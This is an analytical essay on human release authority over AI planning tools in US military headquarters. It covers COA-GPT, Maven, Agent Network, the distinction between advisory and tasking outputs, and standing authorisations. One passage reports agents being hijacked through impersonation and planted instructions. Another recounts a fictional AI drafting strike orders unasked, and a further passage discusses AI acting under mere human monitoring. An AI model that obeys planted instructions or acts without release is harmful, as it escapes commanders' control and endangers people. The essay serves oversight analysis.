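# Human Release Authority over AI Recommendations in Military Planning

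## How a military plan becomes an order, and where AI enters

Release authority is the power to turn a draft into an order, or a proposal into an action, in the name of a command. Military planners mostly do not hold that power. They prepare the work, and a commander decides. Headquarters, especially American ones, now use AI for part of this preparation, including summarising intelligence, drafting plans, ranking options and proposing targets. How much control a person keeps over the result depends on where in the planning process the software is used and what happens to its output next.

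A commander has authority over a unit and is responsible for what it does. Staff officers prepare information, options and draft orders for the commander but do not command. The U.S. Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) states that the commander alone answers to his superior for all that the unit "does or fails to do" and cannot shift this responsibility onto his staff or subordinate commanders. Orders pass from one commander to the next, even when a staff officer wrote them. An AI system that drafts a plan is doing staff work and, like a staff officer, gains no command authority by doing so.

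### The planning steps

The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military decision making process*, which draws on Army doctrine, describes it as a repeating method for understanding a mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997) listed seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and production of orders. The process still has seven steps in current Army doctrine.

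A mission usually arrives as an order from a higher headquarters. The staff collect maps, reports and estimates, and work out how much time they have. In mission analysis, they establish what the higher commander wants, which forces and supplies are available, what they know about the enemy and what they are only assuming. If the staff miss an error here, such as a wrong grid reference or an outdated building survey, it will carry into the options they develop later, however carefully they work.

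The staff then develop several courses of action, each stating who does what, where, when and with which resources. They wargame each one by playing it through against likely enemy responses, then compare the results on criteria such as speed, risk and cost. The commander picks one, alters one, combines two, or rejects them all and has the staff develop new ones. The staff write up the choice as an order, and the headquarters issues it to subordinate units in the commander's name.

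Planning continues after an order is issued because the situation changes. The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a doctrine manual since replaced by later editions, treats planning, preparing, executing and assessing as one continuous activity. U.S. Marine Corps training material teaches officers to issue a fragmentary order, a short message that updates a plan already in force. Under the U.S. Army's 1940 manual, a subordinate who could not comply with an order because the situation had changed was to report this. If he could not report, he was to act on his own judgement within the commander's policy and report his action as early as he could.

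Units can start acting on a plan before the final order is issued. The 1997 manual's diagram shows three warning orders going out before the final one. A warning order tells subordinate units roughly what is coming so that, in the Marine Corps scheme, they can start reconnaissance and preparation while the headquarters is still planning. If a battalion moves its fuel forward on a warning order, the enemy may see the movement.

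Human staffs do not run the process especially well. The U.S. Army's November 2023 handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, was written to reverse bad habits that observers had seen in training exercises. According to its foreword, the method fails without the commander's involvement and a staff that has mastered it. Any claim that AI improves or degrades planning needs to be judged against how human staffs actually perform.

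### Plan and order

*Plans and Orders*, an appendix to an older US Army manual, says that plans and orders are similar in format and content, and that "a plan becomes an order when execution is directed." Until then, the plan may govern further planning or preparatory steps that it names, but nobody carries it out. NATO practice is similar. The handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, describes the operation order as the means by which a headquarters directs that planning be executed.

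A document's layout and polish don't determine whether it is an order. A commander's one-line radio message is an order, while a faultless operations order that a language model produces in a minute, complete with annexes, is a draft.

Conditional plans make the boundary between a plan and an order harder to maintain. According to *Plans and Orders*, a plan specifies the time or conditions under which it takes effect, and the commander usually directs execution once those conditions exist. Someone has to judge whether they do. If the commander relies on software to report, for example, that the enemy has reached a river, that report largely determines whether the commander orders execution. If the report triggers execution by the units directly, the commander's only decision is the one made when the plan was written.

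### How an AI system produces a course of action

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives military decision-makers assessments, options or recommendations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, without a person directing each step. The two overlap because an agent may only prepare advice, but an agent may also act. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives a scheduled search and an email campaign as everyday examples of agents' work. The search changes nothing, while the email campaign reaches other people.

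COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant from 2024, is old by the standards of the field, but its designers published nearly all of it, including the prompt. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it at the US Army's research laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with a vision model for the runs that included a map image. The model received an instruction that it was a commander's assistant and short extracts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre. It also got the mission and terrain in words (cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy, seize an objective in the far corner) and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and coordinates.

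Within seconds the model returned a named plan, a short overview and one command for each friendly unit. Only two commands were available: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The prompt also required the model to justify its own plans by explaining why each was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the others. Staff officers apply those tests to a course of action before the commander sees it.

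A person then viewed the plan on a map and typed corrections, which Goecks and Waytowich had scripted in advance to keep the comparison fair. One sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other assigned the scout unit to hold a bridge and split the remaining ground force into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. Scores rose after each round, but these two human instructions made up a large share of the battle plan, so the rise measures their quality as much as the model's.

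After approval, the system simulated the plan in a militarised version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with 16 friendly units against 17. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each of its own units destroyed. COA-GPT, using only text and no human feedback, scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. The best version, after feedback, scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert's average.

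COA-GPT, however, lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because their system gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the expert and the other programs gave commands throughout. The opponent was also undemanding, since its ground units held fixed positions at the crossings and fired on whatever came into range. The experiment is decent evidence that a language model can draft a workable opening plan very fast, but it did not test whether one can adjust a plan while fighting an enemy that adapts.

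In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses COA-GPT as his case study and warns against relying on numbers of this kind. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares them to the body counts in Vietnam, where American units inflated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. He cites Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. His objection fits COA-GPT's score rather well, because the score gives equal weight to losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one, and has no term for morale, surprise or civilians. A plan with heavy losses can therefore score close to a careful one.

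Army doctrine puts analysis before the commander's choice, but COA-GPT ran its simulations after a human had approved the plan, so whoever approved it had no predicted losses to consider. The program translated the approved plan directly into function calls that moved the units, without anyone writing an order. This is harmless in a game, but the same text served as both the proposal on the screen and the instructions to the force, with a single human approval between the two.

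### What American headquarters are using

Thunderforge comes closest to COA-GPT in purpose. The Defense Innovation Unit, the US Defense Department office that brings in commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands as first users. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that summarises large volumes of information, drafts operations plans and orders, wargames courses of action automatically and compares their advantages and risks. These tasks cover nearly every step between receiving a mission and issuing an order, except the commander's choice. The solicitation's stated aim was to speed up planning while keeping "rigor and human judgment", but it did not specify who must approve what.

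*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the contractor Scale AI, goes further. It describes agents that plan, test and execute complex actions faster than any human staff, and "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. The paper is a sales document, and much of this is written in the future tense. Living plans still deserve attention because a commander who approves one version has not approved the changes the software makes afterwards.

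There is little evidence of benefit so far. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest of 6 October, relays a Breaking Defense item reporting that planning teams in independent tests finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups and did work at least as good. The item identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization" and goes on to describe a new Scale AI eBook. The figure may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without the tester's name and the group sizes.

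Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using computer vision to flag objects in drone video for analysts. It now gives users from forward units up to the President a shared picture and common targeting workflows. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users. He credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He said that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both can be true if one figure refers to a single target and the other to a whole command's programme, but Stanley defined neither. He also stated no limit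 on what Maven does and did not say which decisions a person still makes within those seconds.

GenAI.mil is a general-purpose platform, much broader than a planning tool. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* says it gives personnel access to advanced generative models. It produces text and answers, and staff can use it to build small agents for themselves. Stanley counted 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents in May; Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, gave 1.5 million users in August. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports more than 100,000 agents, which do routine administrative work on unclassified networks within defined boundaries. But the boundary between office work and planning is not firm. One of Stanley's own examples is an agent that gives real-time guidance on the law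 of armed conflict, and a staff officer could carry its answer directly into a mission analysis. Stanley also said the platform had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every forty users.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which it built on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a smaller firm, Lumbra. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says that the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, with first uses in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain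 in charge of every decision.

The express denial covers only targets. It does not mention agents that direct a drone to take a second look or reroute a convoy, although Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) gives the project's remit as battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution". The broader promise that commanders decide everything is hard to reconcile with MeriTalk's account of humans in supervisory roles, since a supervisor might step in only when something looks wrong. The word "select" is also ambiguous, because an agent that reads thousands of reports and presents four targets to a commander determines which targets the commander considers, even if it does not choose which to strike.

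Army Cyber Command is working on the same problem in network operations. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that for each task, his staff ask whether an agent may do it alone or a human should check it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that all of the agents' work has a human in the loop for now, but that the command expects to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

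### An invented example

The following case is invented, and no real headquarters or operation stands behind it.

At 06:00 a headquarters asks its planning agent for three options to resupply two artillery units and close a river crossing within 24 hours. The agent returns three courses of action and a proposed strike list that includes a warehouse last checked seven years ago. The fastest resupply option uses trucks belonging to a neighbouring division. Nobody can reach the commander for 40 minutes.

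In planning terms, the headquarters has developed its courses of action but has not yet analysed, compared or approved them. The warehouse entry on the list reflects a weakness in mission analysis, the previous step. The trucks exist and may be idle, but the option treats them as available even though nobody in the headquarters has asked the division that owns them. The staff can use the 40 minutes to wargame all three options and draft an order for each, which would give them three well-prepared plans.

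## Release authority and who may hold it

Armed forces separated the writing of a message from its release well before language models could draft one. *ACP 121 (G)*, the 2004 edition of a communications manual that allied forces share, distinguishes three parties to a message. The originator is the command or headquarters on whose authority the message is sent, the drafter composes it, and the releasing officer authorises its transmission "for, and in the name of, the originator". Release authority is the same power applied to orders and actions as well as messages. A draft binds nobody until it is released, after which its recipients must treat it as an act of the command, whoever or whatever wrote it.

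The releasing officer decides whether a message is necessary, checks its addressees and form, sets its security classification and urgency, and signs it. Software could do most of the checking, probably more consistently than a tired officer. But a message that passes every check is still a draft until someone decides that it should go out in the command's name.

The drafter and the releasing officer may be the same person, as when a commanding officer writes his own message. Separating the roles guards against mistakes only if two people fill them. If an AI system drafts a message and one officer releases it, that officer may be the only person who reads it before it is sent.

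Being able to send a message is also different from having the authority to release it. Under the older arrangement, the releasing officer signed the message and a communications centre transmitted it. In 2004, *ACP 121 (G)* predicted that a growing number of releasing officers would have message terminals on their desks. An agent working in an officer's account on such a terminal could send an order that nobody had released. The recipients would see a message in the headquarters' name and act on it. A headquarters that wants people to keep release authority has to deny the agent the technical permission to send, because a written rule won't stop an unreleased message from going out.

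Release authority also covers only the units under the holder's command. Under the allied manual, originators normally address only units in their own command organisation. They send anything for other units to the appropriate senior authority, who passes it on. The commander in the invented example therefore cannot release an order to the neighbouring division's trucks, even if the plan is good. He can ask that division for the trucks or take the matter to the headquarters above both.

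### Who signs an operation order

The US Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) sets out how a headquarters signs an operation order. The commander or an authorised representative signs the original copy, and a representative adds the words "For the Commander". The headquarters keeps the signed copy on file. If the commander does not sign, the signature of the staff officer who prepared the order must be authenticated, and the authenticator's name and position appear under the word "OFFICIAL". The commander's surname and rank appear in the signature block either way, so a printed name on a distributed copy does not prove that the commander signed.

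An AI system can fill in every line of this format, including the commander's name, so the name is not evidence that the commander released the order. The evidence is the signature on the file copy, or a digital signature that only its owner can apply. Recipients cannot easily check that the right person released an order, and their acknowledgment confirms only that they have received and understood it.

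Warning orders and fragmentary orders carry the same signature block as the full order, so a change to a plan already in force needs release just as the plan did. This complicates Scale AI's "living plans", because in Army terms each repair that gives a unit a new task is a fragmentary order that someone must sign.

Annexes are a weaker point because, under the 2014 format, either the commander or the principal staff officer for the subject signs an attachment. Target list worksheets belong in an appendix to the fires annex, which the chief of fires prepares. The no-strike list is in a different annex, under the staff lawyer. The seven-year-old warehouse entry in the invented example would be in the fires annex, so the commander could sign the base order without seeing it.

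Marine Corps University's *7-41 Signature*, a page from an officers' course, also teaches that the commander should review and sign the basic order but need not sign every annex. It warns of the common problem of commanders signing before the staff have found and corrected inconsistencies between the order's parts. Software that produces a complete set of annexes in minutes could make this worse, since it adds text much faster than anyone can reconcile it.

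The US Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the appendix that contained this format, so some details may have changed.

### Delegation

*Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer*, a page from a US Navy training manual, explains that the commanding officer is usually the releasing officer but may delegate the authority. If the commander of the invented headquarters has authorised the operations officer to release resupply orders, the division's own trucks can move at once while nobody can reach the commander. Otherwise the drafts wait for 40 minutes, even if the agent finished them in one minute.

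Semper Admin Portal's *Naval Correspondence Messages*, a guide to Marine Corps office procedure, shows how formal even a minor delegation can be. A commander uses a standard written form to authorize someone else to sign official correspondence. The personnel chief keeps the signature cards and checks the limits of the delegation before sending a document to the signer. The unit renews its delegations every year or when a new commander arrives, and keeps the forms for ten years.

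Letters matter less than operation orders, but the same precautions make sense for both. Renewal at a change of command is especially relevant to agents because a software permission doesn't expire unless somebody builds in an expiry date. Without one, an agent could go on acting under the authority of a commander who left a year ago.

### Warning, alert and execute orders

For large American operations, officials far above the headquarters that writes the plan hold release authority. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the US military's joint planning doctrine, planning helps the President and the Secretary of Defense decide when, where and how to employ US forces. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, issues the main orders that move a plan through this process but commands no forces.

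In a warning order, the chairman tells a combatant commander, who runs operations in a region or a field such as transport, to begin developing courses of action. An alert order normally comes after the secretary chooses a course of action, and directs the commander to plan it in detail. An execute order starts the operation, and the chairman issues it only when the President or the secretary directs him to. His role here is much like that of a releasing officer, who sends out an order in the name of someone entitled to give it. Commanders further down issue warning and execute orders to their own subordinates, within the authority they have received.

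### Approval, engagement, veto and monitoring

The alert order is a clear case of approving a plan in principle. The secretary has chosen what the force will do if it acts, but has not yet authorized it to act. A commander does the same thing informally by saying that the second option looks best and asking for a draft order. If an AI agent with access to the transport system treated that remark as permission to dispatch trucks, it would be acting with approval but without a release.

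Authority to engage a target is narrower than release authority. It permits a pilot, a gun crew or a commander to use force against a particular target or kind of target. A general may release the order for an attack and still require a separate decision before anyone fires on a building. A sentry may shoot in self-defence without having the authority to give anyone orders.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an engagement decision in a coalition. At 02:47 a partner country's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" One question the article proposes for such cases is whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the standard in the partner's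 tool. The commander's authority to act comes from Australia, even when an ally supplies the model, the intelligence and the recommendation.

A veto is the power to stop an action already under way. It can look like release authority, because in both cases a person sits at a screen with a choice to make. But if that person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, their radio link is broken or their inbox is full, an action that needs release does not happen until they release it, while an action subject only to a veto goes ahead.

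Monitoring gives a person even less authority. A person monitoring a system can see what it does but may not be able to stop it in time. If an agent reroutes six convoys and an officer then sees the changes on a map, the officer is only monitoring, even if they would have approved all six.

Responsibility after the event is different from release authority. A captain answers for a collision that happened while he was asleep, and under the rule in the US Army's 1940 manual, a commander answers for things he never ordered or knew about. When an official says that commanders remain responsible for an AI system's actions, this does not establish who released those actions. The statement may well be true, but it would be equally true of a system that acted entirely by itself.

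### Whether software can hold release authority

There is a short argument that software cannot have release authority. Release is an exercise of command, command belongs to people whom others can hold to account, and nobody can hold software to account.

Release is an exercise of command, most obviously for an operation order, if command includes authority that someone holds by delegation. Staff officers who command nobody also sign orders, but they use authority the commander has lent them, which is why they sign "For the Commander". Headquarters computers send out status reports all day, but a status report does not direct anyone to do anything, so sending one does not count as release here. This does not settle whether the delegate must be a person.

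Military institutions require that command belong to accountable people. Governments could in principle change this rule, but they have practical reasons to keep it. A superior needs someone to question and, if necessary, relieve, and a court needs someone to try. A commander who expects to answer for an order also has a reason to read it before issuing it. NATO's principles for military AI, as quoted by The Cove, also require "clear human responsibility".

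AI strains this rule but does not abolish it. The Australian commander in the article answers for a recommendation that they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit. If the recommendation is wrong in a way that nobody could have noticed in ninety seconds, punishing the commander seems unfair, but excusing them may leave no one to answer for the deaths. The best reply is probably that the commander answers for choosing to rely on the system under those conditions. This reply works only if the commander can actually refuse. The article ends by reminding its readers that they can say no, but superiors who expect every recommendation to go through in ninety seconds can make refusal an option in name only.

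The law of command responsibility gives another reason to keep a person as the releaser. The article bases accountability on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Australia but which the United States has not ratified. These provisions concern a superior's duty to prevent and punish breaches by subordinates, and their drafters had human subordinates in mind. That causes no difficulty when a commander releases an AI-drafted order, because the commander gave the order. But when a system acts without anyone releasing the action, lawyers have to stretch rules about disobedient or criminal soldiers to cover a machine.

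The claim that software cannot be held to account is true for punishment and liability, but only partly true for explanation and correction. Engineers can examine an agent's records, correct it, retrain it or switch it off, which achieves part of what an inquiry into a human officer would aim for. But nobody can court-martial an agent, and it has no rank, liberty or pension to lose. Companies are not human either, but they have their own money to pay damages and directors who can go to prison. Any penalty on an agent would fall on whoever owns or deployed it.

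So the argument from accountability succeeds as an account of present military practice, but it does not show that a machine would choose worse than an officer. Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon partly over reliability. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better models could overcome that objection but would not affect the argument from accountability, since even a flawless machine could not stand trial. A critic can answer that if the software really is better, requiring an accountable releaser will lead to more deaths. That may be right in some cases, particularly where a human decision would come too late.

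### Automatic defences and standing authorisation

Armed forces faced this problem decades ago in defending ships against missiles. A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx can find an incoming missile by radar, track it and fire without anyone pressing a trigger, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Some land-based air defences have similar modes. The main objection to the claim that software cannot release an action is that these weapons seem to do so every time they fire.

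The usual reply is that the captain released the action by switching on the automatic mode. This was a standing authorisation, which releases a defined class of actions in advance, within stated limits. Here the class is shots at objects that approach the ship as a missile would, and the limits are the gun's short range and how long the mode stays on. A person has already decided that the ship should fire at such objects, and the gun determines whether an object fits the description.

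This reply is convincing for a warship under attack in open water. The captain can say beforehand what the gun will fire at and, given time, would almost always give the same order. It is less convincing when friendly aircraft are returning low and fast towards the ship, because they may fit that description too. The captain then has to narrow the authorisation or switch the mode off.

The reply means little if the authorisation is broad enough. Suppose a commander authorises an agent to strike any military objective in the area whose value outweighs the expected harm to civilians. This authorisation defines a class of actions and sets limits that resemble those of the law of war. Yet the commander has decided almost nothing, because the agent must judge what counts as a military objective and whether its value outweighs the harm. The number of actions taken under an authorisation is a poor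 guide to its breadth. A gun that fires at 200 missiles in one night may be carrying out a single human decision, while an agent that picks one building under the broad authorisation has made a decision of its own.

One way to test an authorisation is to give several competent officers its wording and the same set of facts, then ask which cases it covers. If they nearly always agree, the person who signed it made the decision, but if they often disagree, whoever applies it is making the decision. "Reroute our own trucks around blocked roads, inside the division's area, until 18:00" would probably pass this test, but "Reroute trucks as needed to support the main effort" would not.

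An authorisation must be clearly worded, and the commander must also be willing to defend every action it allows, including the worst. For example, an authorisation to strike every vehicle that stops at a certain house is clear, but it would allow a strike on a doctor's car that stopped there.

The test allows commanders to give subordinates vague orders, as they constantly do, because the choices left open pass to another person with authority, who can answer for them. An order to secure a crossing by nightfall, for example, leaves nearly every choice to the battalion commander who receives it. When a commander gives the same order to a software agent that can task units, nobody who can answer for those choices has made them. An authorisation for software therefore has to be narrower than an order to a competent subordinate, even if the software is just as competent.

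### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

American doctrine now anticipates systems that would make this question much more pressing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to choose what to attack. The revision is unclassified but has not been released, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore depend on the account by Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed the changes. NDTV and The Straits Times carry slightly different versions of that account, the latter under the title *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

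A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from current systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Whether a person has released an action depends on what "initiates" means here. If an AI system initiates an action under a narrow standing authorisation, as a ship's gun does, a person has released it. If the system initiates an action on the basis of its own assessment, nobody has released it, and the person monitoring the system has a veto at most. The passages Bloomberg quotes fit either reading and do not establish whether the monitor could stop anything. The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not by itself permit anyone to field such a system now, but it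 suggests what kind of system the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman, expects to need.

Elsewhere, the doctrine is more cautious. It states that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. In June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its separate policy on autonomy in weapons.

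An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that, whatever tool they use, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their operational area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. This is close to what the Army's manual required in 1940. It leaves responsibility with the commander but does not require anyone to release each action.

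A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. In the version on NDTV, a Pentagon official also replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Earlier that day, the Agent Network announcement had promised that one system does not autonomously select or strike targets, and the official extended that promise to all of the department's AI. Taken literally, the broader promise is hard to reconcile with guns that fire on missiles by themselves, unless the Pentagon does not count their software as AI.

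The reply does not contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter is about future ones. But the official did not say which operational decisions are critical. If the Pentagon does not count an action as critical, an agent could carry it out without anyone releasing it, and the promise of a human in the loop would still hold.

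## Advisory and tasking outputs

An advisory AI output changes nothing outside the planning process unless a person acts on it. A tasking output, without a further human decision, directs a person, unit, sensor, weapon or other system to do something.

In this test, "does anything more" refers only to people who are free to decide whether the action happens. Soldiers who carry out an order are obeying a decision, so an order to a battalion is tasking even though it would change nothing if every soldier ignored it. The test does not depend on an output's wording or on how much harm it could do, so a draft strike order is advisory and a polite request for diesel may be tasking.

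Tasking outputs can be proper, as when a ship's automatic gun acts on them under a standing authorisation. But a person has to release them beforehand, whereas they can release an advisory output later.

### Borderline cases

A summary of overnight intelligence reports is advisory because nothing happens if nobody reads it. A ranked list of options is also advisory, even if the commander has chosen the top option every day for a month.

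A draft order is advisory until someone signs it. Subordinate units that see the draft in a shared folder may start moving fuel before then, but that is their own decision, and the headquarters can hold them accountable for it.

An order that issues unless someone objects within ten minutes is tasking, because it goes out even if nobody acts. Under this arrangement, called default acceptance here, silence counts as approval, so the person at the screen has only a veto. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene that shows how hard default acceptance can be to recognise. An AI system at a US corps headquarters has drafted strike orders without being asked, and a sixty-second countdown runs beside the prompt to authorise fire. The story breaks off at thirty seconds. The orders are advisory if they lapse at zero, but if they issue at zero, they have been tasking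 since the clock started. The screen could look the same either way, so watch officers need to know in advance what happens when the time runs out.

Software that redirects a drone to look more closely at a building has also produced a tasking output, even if no one fires a weapon. The move leaves a road unwatched, and people below may notice the drone circling.

An automatic supply request for shells could be advice or tasking, depending on what the depot does with it, so it can't be classified from its text alone. If a logistics officer at the depot decides whether to fill it, the request is advice to that officer. If the depot's software reserves the shells and issues a loading list on receipt, the request is tasking.

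An entry that software writes to the shared operational map fits neither definition neatly. It directs nobody, but units in the field use the map and see the change immediately. If an entry marks a bridge as mined, convoys with orders to avoid mined bridges will turn round, and routing software may send later ones another way. Such an entry should count as tasking wherever units or machines already have instructions to act on it. A note on a layer that only planners can see is advisory.

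Whether a message from one agent to another is advisory or tasking depends on the whole chain. A planning agent that asks a transport agent for travel times changes nothing. But if the transport agent can dispatch trucks, a message to it may be tasking, however many agents the message passes through first. Such chains can also carry instructions that nobody in the headquarters wrote. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, cite tests in which attackers impersonated agents or planted instructions in the material agents exchanged. Without adequate safeguards, the attacks succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time.

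In the invented example, the three courses of action and the strike list are advisory as long as they stay in the planning system. The option that borrows the neighbouring division's trucks is also advisory, but an automatic booking in that division's transport system would not be. If recommendations were accepted by default after thirty minutes, the resupply order would go out while nobody could reach the commander. If other software sends a drone to check every new entry on the strike list, adding the warehouse is a tasking output, even if the staff see the list as provisional. The flight might be useful, since nobody has checked the warehouse for seven years, but someone should still have authorised it.

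### Ammunition resupply

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), works through two military processes that AI could speed up. The systems it proposes do not exist yet. Its definition of a decision-support system covers more than advice, because one of the six functions it lists is automating steps that carry out a decision. Maven already does this for artillery. Its output is advisory until a human approves, and then becomes tasking as Maven sends target information and fire orders to the guns.

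To supply ammunition to US Army artillery, staff forecast what the guns will need, collect reports of what each unit has left, write and submit an order for more, and then plan and carry out the delivery. Staff check the unit reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and then write the order by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven combine the data and keep an up-to-the-minute draft order, "ready for review and transmission whenever the appropriate commander decides".

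That draft is advisory. Advice becomes tasking partway through the third step, between writing the order and submitting it. However, the report later includes "automate munitions ordering" in its description of the envisaged capability, and "ordering" could cover both writing and submitting. The fourth step has a similar boundary, where a finished delivery plan goes to the transport units as an instruction.

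The forecast would draw on Maven's targets, including those that staff are still developing. With automatic submission, a provisional target, such as the warehouse in the invented example, could therefore lead to shells being loaded onto trucks before anyone had approved the target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is of little help here because an ammunition order is not a weapon.

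A draft that updates itself every minute has to stop updating when the commander opens it for approval. Otherwise the commander may send a different order from the one they read.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

American planners use the joint air tasking cycle to turn a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. The cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets and takes 72 hours from the guidance to the start of flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not examine the first stage, setting objectives, because it is mainly strategic planning. They see a use for AI in the next three stages, which overlap.

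| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Product | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Prioritised target list | Hold current data on every target in one system |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | Master air attack plan | Gather data for the planners who choose weapons, then schedule the aircraft |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Air tasking order | Write out the order in full |

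The target list and the attack plan are advisory, because no aircraft flies on the basis of either. The air tasking order is a directive that gives each mission its aircraft, target, timings, radio frequencies and refuelling. Advice becomes tasking when the headquarters issues this order, normally twelve hours before flying starts. A request for an unusual weapon load could become tasking earlier, if ground crews start loading aircraft in response.

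Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect producing orders to become a push-button operation, which would leave only the time people need to review and approve the result. If a headquarters uses one button to both produce and send an order, it removes that approval. The order's rigid format is also meant for machines to read, so an approving officer may well look at briefing slides generated by the same software instead. The officer would then miss any error that appears in the order but not on the slides.

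The paper also argues that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless decision roles and human oversight change with it. That is probably true, but it means anyone who buys the software for speed will soon want to move or shorten the approval step. The paper lists pressure to cut the time and people involved in decisions among the risks.

### Whether advice can be neutral

An advisory output influences the choice through how it ranks and words the options and which ones it leaves out, even though the word "advisory" can make it sound harmless. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that, through such framing effects, decision-support systems may undermine careful judgement.

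Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that language models are good at producing balanced plans, with evenly weighted objectives and a task for every problem. But he argues that campaigns usually fail because nobody decided which objective should take priority when they could not all be met. A balanced plan hides that missing decision, and AI makes such plans easy to produce. Denzel writes that he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

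Denzel's own team used language models, including a version of Claude available through Maven, to define their headquarters' purpose. The headquarters has military, diplomatic and policy work under several different authorities. Each framing the models produced looked sound at first but failed somewhere, usually because it put one role above the others. The planners compared the failures and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel therefore recommends that staffs show a commander several competing framings and explain where each one fails.

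This is one planner's account, with no comparison group, and he accepts that staffs liked balanced plans before AI. Still, he describes a fault that a check for factual errors would miss. A balanced plan can be accurate in every line but fail to address the question the commander needs to answer.

Wilcox and Metcalf saw a clear case of automation bias at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team in a Pacific wargame asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o, for a plan. Its first recommendation ignored resource limits, and the players built on it for half an hour before they noticed. One player still defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game as a result.

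In another exercise that month, student strategists responding to a Chinese cyber-attack left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan's output did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. One session with one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the students made the same omission and neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

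### Tests of language-model advice in simulated crises

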